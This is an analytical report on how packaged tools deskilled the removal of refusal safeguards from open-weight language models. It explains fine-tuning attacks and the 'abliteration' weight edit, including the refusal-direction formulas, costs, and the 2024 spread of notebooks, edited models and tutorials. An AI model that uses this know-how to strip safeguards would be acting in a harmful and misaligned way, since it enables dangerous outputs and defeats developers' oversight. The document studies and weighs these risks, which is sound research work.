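# How Ready-Made Tools Lowered the Skill Needed to Remove Safeguards from Open-Weight Language Models

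## What safeguard removal demands of the person who does it

A language model produces text by running its input through a very large set of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets during training. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WXXI News, 2026) compares them to the knobs and dials on a machine. The companies behind the best-known chatbots keep their weights on their own servers. Other developers publish theirs, and anyone can download these open-weight models, run them on their own computer and alter them. Safeguard removal means changing the weights so that the model stops refusing requests its developer trained it to refuse.

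Researchers first removed safeguards using methods they had worked out and code they had written themselves. Packaged programs now do much of the same work for people who could not have worked out the methods or written the code. To judge how much easier the job has become, we need to know what a person originally needed to do it.

### What a developer publishes

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed, lists seven levels of access to AI models. At the most closed level, nobody outside the company can use the model. At the next levels, people can chat with it through an app, connect their own software to it, or pay the company to adapt it for them. Only the last three levels give users the weights, and they differ in the training code, training data and licence terms that come with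 the weights. Most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data, so the everyday name for these models, "open source", is usually wrong. The difference hardly matters for safeguard removal, because the weights are enough.

Open-weight models can also take up less room than a newcomer might expect. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the smaller of the company's two open-weight models has 20.9 billion parameters in a 12.8 GiB file and runs on a machine with 16 GB of memory. Training the larger one took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 240 years for a single chip, and anyone can download the result for free. Among the largest models is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI. The Indian Express, in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, put it in the 3-trillion-parameter class, which makes it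 more than a hundred times the size of OpenAI's smaller model and too large for any laptop.

Developers have good reasons to publish model weights. Thinking Machines Lab, in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), calls safe open-weight models public goods because they let many people take part in development and safety work. Bengio and colleagues note that people can adapt a model to a minority language or keep sensitive data on their own device. These uses, like safeguard removal, all depend on the holder's freedom to change the model.

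### How a model learns to refuse

A language model gets most of its knowledge in pre-training, when it learns patterns from an enormous body of text. Post-training then shapes how it behaves, mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate the model's answers, and the training process adjusts the weights to make answers like the highly rated ones more likely. If raters prefer a polite refusal to a recipe for explosives, the model becomes more likely to refuse. OpenAI used a related technique, deliberative alignment, to teach its open-weight models to refuse "a wide range of content", including illicit advice.

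Refusing is a learned behavior stored in the same weights as the model's grammar and knowledge of chemistry, not in a separate module. Removing refusals used to take expertise because someone had to find a way to change this one behavior without damaging the model's other abilities.

Removing a model's refusals leaves its knowledge mostly unchanged. A model that declines to explain something may have learned a good deal about it in pre-training, or very little, and removing the refusal exposes whatever is there without adding to it. In what follows, compliance means that a model answers a request, and competence means that the answer is correct and useful. A model can therefore become compliant on a subject and still lack competence in it.

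### What stops binding after the download

A company that runs its own model can put safeguards around it as well as inside it. It can screen incoming requests, filter what the model writes, keep logs and shut the system off. These safeguards run on the company's servers, in software separate from the model, and don't come with the weights. Help Net Security, in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), reported on a joint paper in which Microsoft and NVIDIA tell businesses that open-weight models often arrive as bare files, and that safeguards a provider runs "are no longer universally enforceable". Some developers publish filtering software with a model, but the person with the files decides whether to switch it on.

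Anyone who runs the model at home is already outside these outer safeguards, so avoiding them takes no skill. The model's refusals come with the file, and they are the only layer that takes work to remove.

Developers have begun to plan for this. OpenAI acknowledges in its model card that it cannot add protections or revoke access after release, and that some customers will need to rebuild for themselves the protections its hosted products include. TechNode reported in *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, adopted a policy in December 2026 requiring tests without service-level safeguards for any model it may publish, because downstream users could run it that way.

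Developers also can't monitor how a model is used once it has been downloaded, because it runs on the user's computer, offline if the user likes. Nor can they fix a fault for everyone at once, as the operator of a hosted service can. Websites that host model files can take a copy down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier for many casual wrongdoers, but anyone who saved the file still has it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the safeguards on released weights as "relatively easy to remove", though who would find it easy depends on the method.

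### Two routes into the weights

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. Someone assembles pairs of requests and answers, and software repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to bring its output closer to the example answers. Companies routinely do this to improve a model at tasks such as drafting contracts or writing medical notes. Post-training instils refusals by much the same process, so further training can erode them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises the early studies, which showed how little this took. Yang and colleagues needed roughly one hundred examples. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat for under $200 of computing. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less computing because it trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Qi and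 colleagues found that even harmless training data weakens a model's refusals, so a business can lose some of them unintentionally.

Editing the weights directly requires no training, so nobody has to write a hundred example answers. Researchers found that a particular direction in a model's internal activations, the refusal direction, is strongly present when the model is about to refuse, and that editing the weights can stop the model from expressing it. Hobbyists named this edit abliteration, and the name has since spread to related edits. The hard part is understanding the model's internals well enough to find the direction and remove it without breaking anything else.

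### Five inputs and four tiers

Deskilling moves expertise from a person into a tool, so that someone less skilled can get a similar result. The term comes from the study of factory work, where it usually describes what workers lose, but here it describes what the tool's users gain. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told WXXI News that removing a model's safeguards used to be a job for a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory, and that anyone with an internet connection and a laptop costing about $400 can now do it.

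Schwartz sells protection against this kind of threat, and he was giving his impression rather than reporting a measurement. His sentence also combines a change in cost (the cheap laptop) with a change in skill (the senior data scientist), and either can happen without the other. Lermen and colleagues spent only $200 on computing time, but they relied on already knowing how to use LoRA.

To keep such things apart, the sections that follow break the job into five inputs.

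| Input | What somebody has to supply |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of the method | An understanding of what to change in the model, and why that change removes refusals |
| Code | Working software that makes the change on the model in question |
| Data | The examples or test requests that the method needs |
| Computing power | A machine, owned or rented, large enough to hold and process the model |
| Judgement of the result | The ability to tell whether the edited model still refuses, whether the edit damaged it, and whether its answers are any good |

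People can be sorted into four tiers of expertise. A researcher can devise a method for removing safeguards. A practitioner could not devise one but can adapt machine-learning code that fails on a new model. A tool user can install and run a packaged program. An end user can only download a finished model or chat with one. A new tool lowers the skill required when it lets people on a lower tier get a result that used to require a higher one.

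This is a working scale for comparing the tools in the following sections. It is unofficial, and its categories overlap. A patient tool user with good instructions can be hard to distinguish from a practitioner. Many practitioners also know nothing about chemistry or network security, which matters when they have to judge a model's answers on those subjects.

Before OpenAI released its open-weight models, it tested what an attacker could do with the larger one by fine-tuning it for biological, chemical and cyber tasks with what the company calls its "field-leading training stack". The model still fell short of the company's threshold for high capability. The test measured what the most skilled people could get out of that model. It did not address how little skill a person needs to remove the refusals.

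The inputs to safeguard removal are separate, as they are in printing a photograph. Someone working in a darkroom needs to know how long to leave the paper in the developer and at what temperature. They need an enlarger and trays, which correspond to the code, and a roll of exposed film, which corresponds to the data. They also have to pay for paper, chemicals and a darkroom, and judge whether the finished print is too dark. A chart of developing times on the wall removes most of the need for the first input, knowledge, but leaves the other four unchanged.

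Ready-made tools supply the knowledge and the software for removing safeguards, but the user still has to choose a capable model, pay for the computing, and check the result. If anything, checking has become harder. Someone who removes safeguards by hand and gets a poor result has some idea what went wrong, while someone who relies on a tool cannot tell whether the fault lies in the original model or in the tool.

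A phone camera does away with film, the photo lab and the bill for developing. Some phones even take over a little of the judgement by flagging shots in which somebody blinked. The person holding the phone still has to decide whether the picture is worth keeping.

Software can count how many test requests a model still refuses after its safeguards are removed, but judging whether its answers are right takes someone who knows the subject. People who turn to a model because they do not know the subject are badly placed to check.

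### Skill and incentive

Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that "many users will not have the skill or incentive to remove safeguards" from open-weight models, and added that highly motivated malicious actors remain a concern. This section tests that claim. Ready-made tools can substitute for skill, but they cannot give users the incentive.

The wording leaves open whether these many users lack both the skill and the wish to remove safeguards or only one of them. The distinction matters because a better tool changes nothing for people who don't want a model without safeguards, whether or not they could make one. It can change the behaviour only of people who already want such a model but could not make one themselves. WXXI News gives an example from Alice's research. On a cybercrime forum, one user asked how to get around a model's guardrails to make scam calls, and another recommended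 a packaged program. WXXI News does not report whether the first user ran it.

Nobody knows how many people have an incentive to remove safeguards. The models run locally, so no company has usage figures to publish, and the evidence about motives is anecdotal. A member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to destroy a building. Other motives are ordinary or even respectable. Several people on X said they used altered models to make pornography, security researchers have uses for a model that will discuss attacks, and police may want to simulate an attack. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote one of the removal programs, objects on principle to a very small set of companies deciding what is acceptable. Wanting the safeguards gone is therefore weak evidence of wanting to do harm, and the people who have a reason to remove them certainly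 outnumber those whose reason is harmful.

A tool gives nobody a motive to remove safeguards, but it reduces the effort required, so a weak motive is enough. Bengio and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they remark that simply making a copy harder to find on hosting sites deters many casual wrongdoers. If a missing download link is enough to stop such people, having to study machine learning for weeks would surely stop them too, but having to run a program for a few minutes probably would not.

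## How editing a model's weights removes refusal

The idea behind abliteration comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They worked in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model, and presented the result partly to show that the field has practical uses. In each of 13 chat models, they found one direction that largely controlled refusal. When they erased it, the model stopped refusing most harmful requests, and when they added it, the model refused harmless ones. They then made the erasure permanent by editing the weights.

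### Refusal as a difference between two averages

A model's activations change with each request, while its weights stay the same. The model turns each piece of an incoming text into a list of numbers, and each layer adds to those numbers before passing them to the next layer. These running totals are the activations, and their values at the last layer determine which word the model produces next.

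A list of numbers is also a vector, which we can picture as an arrow. The activation (5, 0) is an arrow that runs five units to the right. Real activations have thousands of numbers, so we can't draw them, but the arithmetic is the same. Many researchers suspect that models represent concepts as directions in this space. For example, an activation that reaches further along the direction for positive sentiment would go with more positive text. Arditi and colleagues looked for such a direction for refusal.

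They ran each model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, averaged the activations for each set, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. Requests differ in topic, length and wording, but averaging cancels out most of those differences. The subtraction leaves whatever the harmful requests have in common and the harmless ones lack.

Suppose the harmful average is (4, 6) and the harmless average is (1, 2). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8), which points the same way and has length 1. The examples below use this as the refusal direction. A real model gives many such differences, because the activations vary by layer and by position in the text. Some of them control refusal much better than others, so someone has to choose which one to use.

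### The subtraction, and what it can damage

To erase a direction from an activation, we work out how far the activation reaches along that direction and take away exactly that much. In symbols:

x′ = x − (r · x) r

Here x is the activation, r is the refusal direction with length one, and r · x is their dot product, found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. If r is (0.6, 0.8) and x is (5, 0), the dot product is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3. The part to remove is 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4), so (5, 0) becomes (3.2, −2.4).

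| Activation before | Reach along the refusal direction | Activation after |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5 | (0, 0) |
| (4, −3) | 0 | (4, −3) |
| (5, 0) | 3 | (3.2, −2.4) |

The subtraction reduces the first activation to zero because it lies entirely along the refusal direction, and leaves the second unchanged because it is perpendicular to that direction.

Now suppose the horizontal axis measures something useful, such as how strongly a text concerns medicine. The activation (5, 0) was then purely about medicine. But the medicine axis and the refusal direction overlap, so removing refusal shrinks the medicine value from 5 to 3.2. It also changes the vertical value from 0 to −2.4, which later layers may treat as information. An edit aimed only at refusal can therefore damage another ability.

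The damage depends on the overlap. In the example, the overlap is 0.6, so the feature loses 0.6 squared, or 36 percent, of its strength. With an overlap of 0.1, it would lose 1 percent. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions hardly overlap. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, puts the overlap expected by chance at 0.012 in OLMo-3, a model with 7 billion parameters. So there is good reason to expect the subtraction to be nearly harmless, provided that refusal is unrelated to the abilities worth keeping.

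Removing refusal can impair a model's moral judgement. Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction from several models and gave them 48 scenarios to judge as right or wrong. OLMo-3's accuracy barely changed, but that of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B fell from 75 to about 60 percent, or from 36 correct answers to 29. Removing random directions of the same size left Llama's accuracy at about 75 percent. At half strength, the edit lowered Llama's accuracy without changing how often it refused. The test was small, but the comparison with random directions makes chance an unlikely explanation for the drop.

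Researchers add steering vectors to a model's activations to shift some behaviour, often one that has nothing to do with safety. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that, across six models, these vectors also changed how easy it was to get past a model's refusals, depending on how closely they lined up with the refusal direction. Vectors that pointed along it made the models harder to get past, and vectors that pointed against it made them easier.

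### Why one edit to the weights is enough

The subtraction described so far happens while the model is running, and it requires special software to change every activation. Arditi and colleagues showed that doing the same subtraction once, on the weights, gives the same result.

Each layer adds to the running total through a matrix, which is a table of weights. Each column of the matrix represents an arrow, and the layer adds these arrows together in amounts that depend on the request. If none of the columns has a component along the refusal direction, no mixture of them can have one either.

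Take a matrix with the columns (5, 0) and (3, 4), and a request that calls for two of the first column and one of the second. The layer's output is 2 × (5, 0) + (3, 4) = (13, 4). Its reach along (0.6, 0.8) is 11, and subtracting that part leaves (6.4, −4.8). Now edit the columns in advance instead. They become (3.2, −2.4) and (0, 0), and the same request produces 2 × (3.2, −2.4), which is again (6.4, −4.8). The two routes agree whatever amounts the request calls for. In the paper's notation, with W for the matrix:

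W′ = W − r rᵀ W

This is the earlier formula applied to every column. Mathematicians call it a rank-one edit because everything it removes from the matrix lies along a single direction. Once every matrix that writes to the running total has been edited this way, no layer can add anything along the refusal direction. The result is an ordinary model file, the same size as before, that runs without special software. People can use it without knowing that anyone changed it, so one skilled person can do the work for many unskilled ones.

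The match is exact only if the subtraction is applied everywhere the model could write the direction. When Reblitz-Richardson erased the direction from OLMo-3's activations after just one layer, the model switched between complying and refusing on 50 of 100 harmful requests, but 33 of those switches were from complying to refusing.

### Thirteen models, tested in both directions

Arditi and colleagues tested chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Some developers had taught their models to refuse through further training on example answers, and others through training on preferences between answers. The finding held for both kinds of training, which makes it less likely to be the result of one company's method.

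The researchers tested 13 models on 100 harmful requests. The unedited models refused nearly all of them, and erasing the direction sharply reduced refusals across the 13 models. The researchers scored the answers in two ways. A simple program looked for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", but this method counts gibberish as compliance because gibberish contains no apology. A separate model, trained to detect harmful content, therefore checked whether the answers were unsafe. Neither score measures whether a harmful answer was correct.

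The researchers also ran the opposite test, adding the direction while the models responded to 100 harmless requests. The models began refusing them. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B refused on the ground that yoga can be dangerous. Erasing a direction might stop refusals only by breaking something that refusal depends on, but a direction that also causes refusals when added is much more likely to be part of the mechanism that produces them.

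A smaller experiment gave similar evidence. Some attacks leave the weights alone and add a strange-looking string to the end of a request. In the smallest Qwen model, one such string reduced activity along the refusal direction to about the level seen with a harmless request, while random strings of the same length did not. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only one such string in one model.

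The edited models did not comply with every request, and compliance could depend on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's request. On a different set of 159 harmful requests, the edited 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 complied with 4.4 percent when it ran with its developer's default system prompt and 62.9 percent without it. For the largest Qwen model, the two figures were almost equal, at 78.0 and 79.2 percent. Arditi and colleagues suspect that the edit removes trained refusal but leaves the ability to follow instructions, and Llama 2's default prompt explicitly tells it to avoid harmful content. Someone who did not know about the prompt's effect could easily think a successful edit had failed.

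The researchers also gave the edited models standard tests of ability. On general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics, the largest model in each family scored within 1.5 points of its original, sometimes above it. But on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, scores fell for all five models, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. The researchers note that its questions cover conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss. That looks like the overlap in the toy example, though they did not prove it. They considered all their measures flawed in some way, and later researchers have measured the loss of ability more thoroughly.

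They estimated that editing a 70-billion-parameter model would cost under $5 in computing. Lermen and colleagues had spent up to $200 fine-tuning a model of the same size.

### What the method made unnecessary

Fine-tuning on harmful examples requires both harmful requests and harmful answers, and the answers are unpleasant to write and hard to judge without knowing the subject. Arditi and colleagues needed only the requests. They also needed no training run, so nobody had to decide how long to train or notice when training had gone wrong. These changes probably mattered more than the $195 saving, since anyone willing to spend $5 on removing a model's refusals could most likely find $200.

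In June 2024, using the method still required considerable knowledge. Someone starting from the paper had to know what an activation was, how to record one while a model ran, and which parts of a given model to change. They then had to choose a direction. Arditi and colleagues wrote that their way of extracting the direction was "likely not optimal" and relied on several rules of thumb. They regarded the paper as proof that such a direction exists rather than a study of how best to find it.

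In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found that for many models, especially in the Qwen 2.5 family, most of the candidate directions produced by averaging did too much damage to the model's other abilities to be usable. Directions they found by a different method did about 40 percent less damage on TruthfulQA, on average. So two people could apply the same formula to the same model and get noticeably different results, and each would have to test the model to know which they had.

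On the scale of expertise used here, this work required a researcher, or a strong practitioner willing to follow the paper patiently. Arditi and colleagues judged that publishing the method "marginally lowers the bar", since people could already remove refusals by fine-tuning. That seems fair for the people able to do the work in 2024, but it overlooks how easily much of the method can be automated. Averaging, subtracting and editing are fixed calculations, the same for every model apart from details, so they are easy to put into a program. Choosing the direction and judging the result were harder to automate.

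### One direction or several

Other researchers soon disputed the claim in the paper's title that refusal lies along a single direction. If the claim is correct, a program can remove refusal by finding that direction and subtracting it, but this may leave some refusal behind if it is spread over several directions.

Wollschläger and colleagues made the main case that several directions control refusal. Instead of comparing averages, they used an optimisation procedure to search directly for these directions, and found cones of them. A cone here means every arrow that can be made by mixing a few basic arrows in positive amounts. For example, mixing "up" and "right" on a sheet of paper can produce any arrow between the two. In every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones with up to five basic arrows in which directions picked at random still controlled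 refusal. Larger models seemed to have larger cones, possibly because their activations contain more numbers (5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, compared with 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter version). As the cones grew, though, more of the directions inside them controlled refusal poorly.

Five directions could still reflect a single mechanism, so Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether removing one direction changed how strongly another showed up in later layers. Directions at right angles to each other often failed this test, because the layers in between mix them together. But the search also found directions that passed, and in a small Gemma model, removing at least four of these together defeated more refusals than removing the original direction did. This is the best evidence that refusal has separate parts. One weakness, which the researchers acknowledge, is that they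 optimised all their directions towards the same target answers. They had produced those answers using the averaging method, so the new directions may be different routes to one result.

A model may refuse a request because it is dangerous, incomplete, beyond the model's abilities, or based on the assumption that the model has a body. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma, the typical overlap between two of these directions was 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 would mean the same direction, and some pairs were nearly at right angles. Adding almost any of the 11 still had much the same effect, making the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. Only the way it refused changed, with one direction producing talk of illegality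 and another producing short, confused replies.

Removing the safety direction suppressed refusals on safety grounds, but the models still declined roughly 30 to 50 percent of the incomplete or impossible requests. Removing a direction common to all 11 kinds of refusal reduced every kind. Joad and colleagues conclude that the kinds share a core but differ in smaller ways. This leaves room for both camps' views, and the paper's evidence seems to me to support it.

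The evidence supports this, but all three models are small, and the researchers make no claim about models with 70 billion parameters or more.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, measured how many directions are needed to control refusal. They defined a behaviour's dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that reliably controls it, beyond which adding more brings little or no improvement. They tried one, two, three and five directions on a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. One direction was enough to control refusals that come from safety training. Even five were too few for refusals that come from an instruction, such as when a model is told to turn down every request and then asked about nuclear fusion.

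They also found that three different ways of computing a safety direction gave distinct directions that worked about equally well. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from two claims that sound alike but can both be true. Arditi and colleagues showed that one direction is enough in the models they tested, and Wollschläger and colleagues showed that other directions also work.

Removing more directions than necessary can also weaken other behaviour. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) used the subtraction to make steering vectors safer, removing refusal from them so that they would no longer weaken a model's safety. In tests on a Qwen model with one, two, four and eight refusal directions, removing one worked best. Removing more weakened the behaviour the vector was meant to produce, without a matching gain in safety. As in the toy example, subtracting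 a direction also removes part of any behaviour that overlaps with it, and the more directions are removed, the more overlap there can be.

*Minionese* (2026), a benchmark of safety across many languages, reports that the main refusal direction in Qwen, Aya and Llama models carries over from English to other languages, while additional directions depend on the language. One in Aya pointed the wrong way for Japanese and Korean, and one in Qwen singled out Arabic. In the benchmark's fourth tier of languages, even the main direction hardly distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. The study attributes this to an earlier step, in which the models barely detect harm in those languages.

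The refusal direction comes from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, so it could represent harm rather than refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found harmfulness represented mainly at the end of the user's request, and refusal at the end of the markers that follow it. The researchers asked models whether a harmless request, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room, could cause harm. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to yes, but pushing them along the refusal direction left it at no. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests hardly changed their internal representation of harmfulness. Refusal directions were also more alike across types of risk than harmfulness directions were, which gives some support to the idea of a single refusal direction.

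gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's open-weight models, is the clearest counterexample to the idea that a single direction controls refusal in every model. Reblitz-Richardson's single-direction edit removed every refusal on the test requests from OLMo-3 and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. It cut Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate only from 90 to 47.5 percent, though it was a lighter edit than that of Arditi and colleagues, made at one layer. In gpt-oss-20b, the most successful direction that left the output coherent reversed 4 percent of refusals. Another removed 88 percent, but only by turning the output into nonsense, which a program that only counted apologies would have scored as a success. Reblitz-Richardson attributes the model's resistance to its refusal being spread along the chain of reasoning it writes before answering. Some defences try to spread refusal out on purpose.

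## From research post to community notebook, April to June 2024

Hobbyists were using the method in the spring of 2024, before the full paper appeared and before most of these doubts about the single direction arose. Andy Arditi and his co-authors first described their finding in a blog post on 27 April. The full preprint (a paper released before peer review) is dated 17 June, and they announced it the next day. In the 52 days between the post and that announcement, other people wrote shared code, released finished models, published a tutorial and gave the technique its lasting name.

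### Fifty-two days

The April post explained how to find the refusal direction and subtract it from the weights. From the first day, it also linked to a notebook with working code for a small example. A notebook is a document that mixes explanation with blocks of code, which readers can run in a web browser on a computer that Google provides. The test requests were public too, because other researchers had already collected them to measure how safely models behave.

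The comments on the post give some idea of how much skill the method still required. One practitioner rewrote the demonstration with different software so that it would run on Meta's Llama 3, and shared the result. Another had reproduced the finding on several models but needed help with Llama 3, where the edit worked on some requests and failed on others. Arditi, the method's inventor, replied that picking the direction was the most finicky part and the part he was least satisfied with, and told the reader which directions he had used.

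The earliest dated model, an edited version of Llama 3 70B, was listed as published on 7 May, ten days after the post. Its maker, a developer known as FailSpy, had subtracted the refusal direction and tried to leave the rest of Meta's training unchanged. By June, FailSpy had also released a notebook adapted from the researchers' own and a library (a package of reusable code) for people who did not care about the technical details. The finished model mattered more than either to people with no skill, because by early May they could use the result of the research without anyone in the tiers between them and the researchers learning anything. They still needed a large machine, since a model with 70 billion parameters is too big for an ordinary laptop.

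Maxime Labonne's tutorial *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration* (2024) gave beginners a worked example before the researchers announced their preprint. The article is dated 13 June, 47 days after the post and five days before the preprint announcement. However, Labonne's own announcement, which already links to the article, is dated 4 June, so he may have revised or republished it in between. If the earlier date is right, the tutorial came out 38 days after the post and two weeks before the preprint announcement.

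| Step | What it supplied | What the user still had to supply | Lowest tier that could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blog post and demonstration, 27 April | The method and example code | Changes to the code for other models, choice of direction, computing power, checking | Practitioner |
| FailSpy's edited Llama 3, 7 May | The finished result | A large machine, checking | End user |
| FailSpy's notebook and library, by June | Reusable code | A model, computing power, checking | Practitioner, or a very patient tool user |
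| Labonne's tutorial, June | Explanation, simplified code and both sets of requests | Choice of direction, computing power, checking, repair | Tool user for the edit, practitioner for a good result |
| Preprint, 17 June | A more careful way to choose the direction, with code and tests | Computing power, changes to the code for other models | Practitioner |

### A tutorial that still left the hard parts to the reader

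Labonne adapted FailSpy's notebook to make it simpler and easier to understand, and he published the code as part of a free course on language models. He explained each step in a paragraph or two before showing the code. He also packaged the harmful and harmless requests as two ready-made downloads, so readers didn't have to collect them.

Labonne left readers to choose a direction by reading the model's replies. The notebook calculated many candidate directions and tested twenty of them on four harmful requests. It discarded any reply containing "I cannot" or "I can't" and printed the rest. Labonne read through them and picked a candidate that had produced an uncensored answer to all four requests. If no candidate did, he advised trying other places in the model, other layers or other requests, though trying other places only helps a reader who knows what they are.

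Four requests is a small test, and it mostly measures whether the model has stopped refusing. The April post used the same criterion to choose its direction, but with more requests. In the preprint, Arditi and colleagues set a stricter standard. They tested each candidate direction on 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, looking for one that removed refusals when erased, caused refusals when added, and otherwise changed the model as little as possible. The tutorial left out the last condition, which guards against damage to the model.

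Labonne's edit damaged his model, an 8-billion-parameter blend of several people's versions of Llama 3 that had beaten Meta's original by a wide margin on standard tests. Its scores fell on every test in the two collections he ran before and after the edit. Arditi and colleagues' edits had hardly changed most such scores. Labonne's blend may have been more fragile than the models they tested, or his method of choosing a direction may have been worse. He did not run a comparison that would show which explanation was right.

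Labonne then repaired the model, the step in his article that demands the most skill. He expected ordinary fine-tuning on example answers to make the model worse, because Llama 3 8B responded badly to it. He instead used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one in each. He ran it with a general-purpose fine-tuning toolkit, using a configuration file of more than fifty settings (some of them blank). The training took 6 hours and 45 minutes on six professional graphics cards, equivalent to about 40 hours on a single card.

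The repair recovered most of the lost performance. The model did not improve at school mathematics, and Labonne guessed that his training data held too few mathematics problems. He announced that the repaired model had the highest score of any 8-billion-parameter model on the general knowledge test of a well-known public leaderboard.

In this case, the edit alone made the model worse, and Labonne needed the data, computing power and training experience that the edit was supposed to make unnecessary to repair it. He also had to think to run the tests. A reader who stopped after the edit would have had a model that answered every test request and gave no outward sign of being worse.

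*What Does Abliteration Actually Cost*, a later post, tested one of the most popular edited models, a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen with about 216,000 downloads. The edit had lowered the model's general knowledge score by less than one point, but its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, had dropped by about six. The publisher described the edit as crude.

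A notebook also lets people run a method without understanding why it works. Under Labonne's announcement, a student on an AI safety course described trying to remove the concept of "cat" from Llama 3 8B. The student had written 50 requests about cats and 50 similar ones about other things, calculated the difference, and tried subtracting it at every layer, but this did not remove the concept. Labonne replied that the method relies on refusal having a single direction, and that he did not expect "cat" to be as simple. The student had probably used the code and data correctly, but lacked the knowledge that would have ruled out the experiment or at least made its failure unsurprising.

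*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of thousands of edited models by 10a Labs, concludes that removing safeguards required working knowledge of a model's internals until November 2025. That is slightly too strict for Labonne's own example, which a patient tool user could have run from start to finish without changing a line. It is about right for any other model, because the notebook's underlying software accepted only models it already recognised, and Labonne needed a workaround by FailSpy to load his.

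### Where the name came from

Arditi and colleagues used "directional ablation" for subtracting the direction while the model was running and "weight orthogonalization" for editing the weights. Machine-learning researchers use "ablation", a surgical term for removing tissue, to mean removing part of a system to see what changes. FailSpy combined "ablation" with "obliteration" to get "abliteration". The word appears in the title of the model dated 7 May, so it was probably in use within ten days of the post.

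Labonne's article spread the term, and some people assumed he had invented it. One reader told him the term bothered them and proposed "debridement", after the French *débrider* (to unbridle). Labonne answered that FailSpy had coined the term and that he was "barely a messenger".

In the same discussion, he described the technique as fine-tuning without retraining and said that removing refusals was only one use for it. FailSpy had used it to give Llama 3 a gloomy personality. This looser sense helps explain why people now use the word for edits quite different from the original.

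### Whether the researchers should have published

In the April post, the researchers wrote that they did not think they were adding any risk, because people already knew that fine-tuning could strip a model's safeguards cheaply. They also wrote that, for every chat model they had tested, the developer had published the base model, which had not been through safety training and so had no refusals to remove.

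The argument about base models is the weaker of the two. A base model continues text and has not learned to answer questions, so getting useful replies from one takes some practice. The edit is more convenient because it gives people the finished assistant with its refusals removed.

The argument about fine-tuning is strong, because Eric Hartford had released a model in 2023 that he fine-tuned on data with the refusals taken out. End users could therefore download an uncensored assistant a year before the post. The idea of using a direction was not entirely new either. Andy Zou, who had published related work in 2023, objected under the post that his team's paper and public demonstration had already shown that one direction could get a model past its refusals. Other readers disputed how similar the two methods were, and the April version did seem to do less damage to the model. But if Zou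 was even partly right, not publishing the post would have delayed the method by months at most.

By June, Arditi and colleagues had moved from saying their work added no new risk to saying it slightly lowered the bar for removing safeguards, without substantially changing the risk of publishing model weights. They based this judgement on the models of the time, which they thought had relatively low potential for misuse. They expected that potential to grow, perhaps soon, as models improved.

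A cheaper and simpler method saves an afternoon for people who already know how to fine-tune, but it also lets people who could not have managed the training remove a model's safeguards.

The researchers supplied some of the evidence for this reply. A sceptical commenter doubted that anyone who only wanted to remove refusals would choose the edit over careful fine-tuning. Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, answered that it would suit people short of memory or computing power, and that it could remove refusals from a 70-billion-parameter model in minutes. He added that Simon Lermen, who had co-written the study on fine-tuning Llama 2 for under $200, had since used the edit on Llama 3 70B with Arditi's help. If an expert in fine-tuning found the edit more convenient, less skilled people probably would too. There is some tension between presenting a method as simpler than earlier ones and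 treating its simplicity as unimportant for misuse. The two positions are consistent only if the method saves little effort, but the saving was not small for the least skilled users.

Still, the April post alone made the method usable only by practitioners. FailSpy and Labonne made it accessible to more people, and Labonne's article covers the ethics in half a sentence. The researchers could not control what others built on their work, but they could have predicted it, since the calculation is short and they had attached code. They also showed developers that anyone who wanted to remove a model's refusals could do so, and a developer who didn't know this would have made worse decisions about releasing more capable models.

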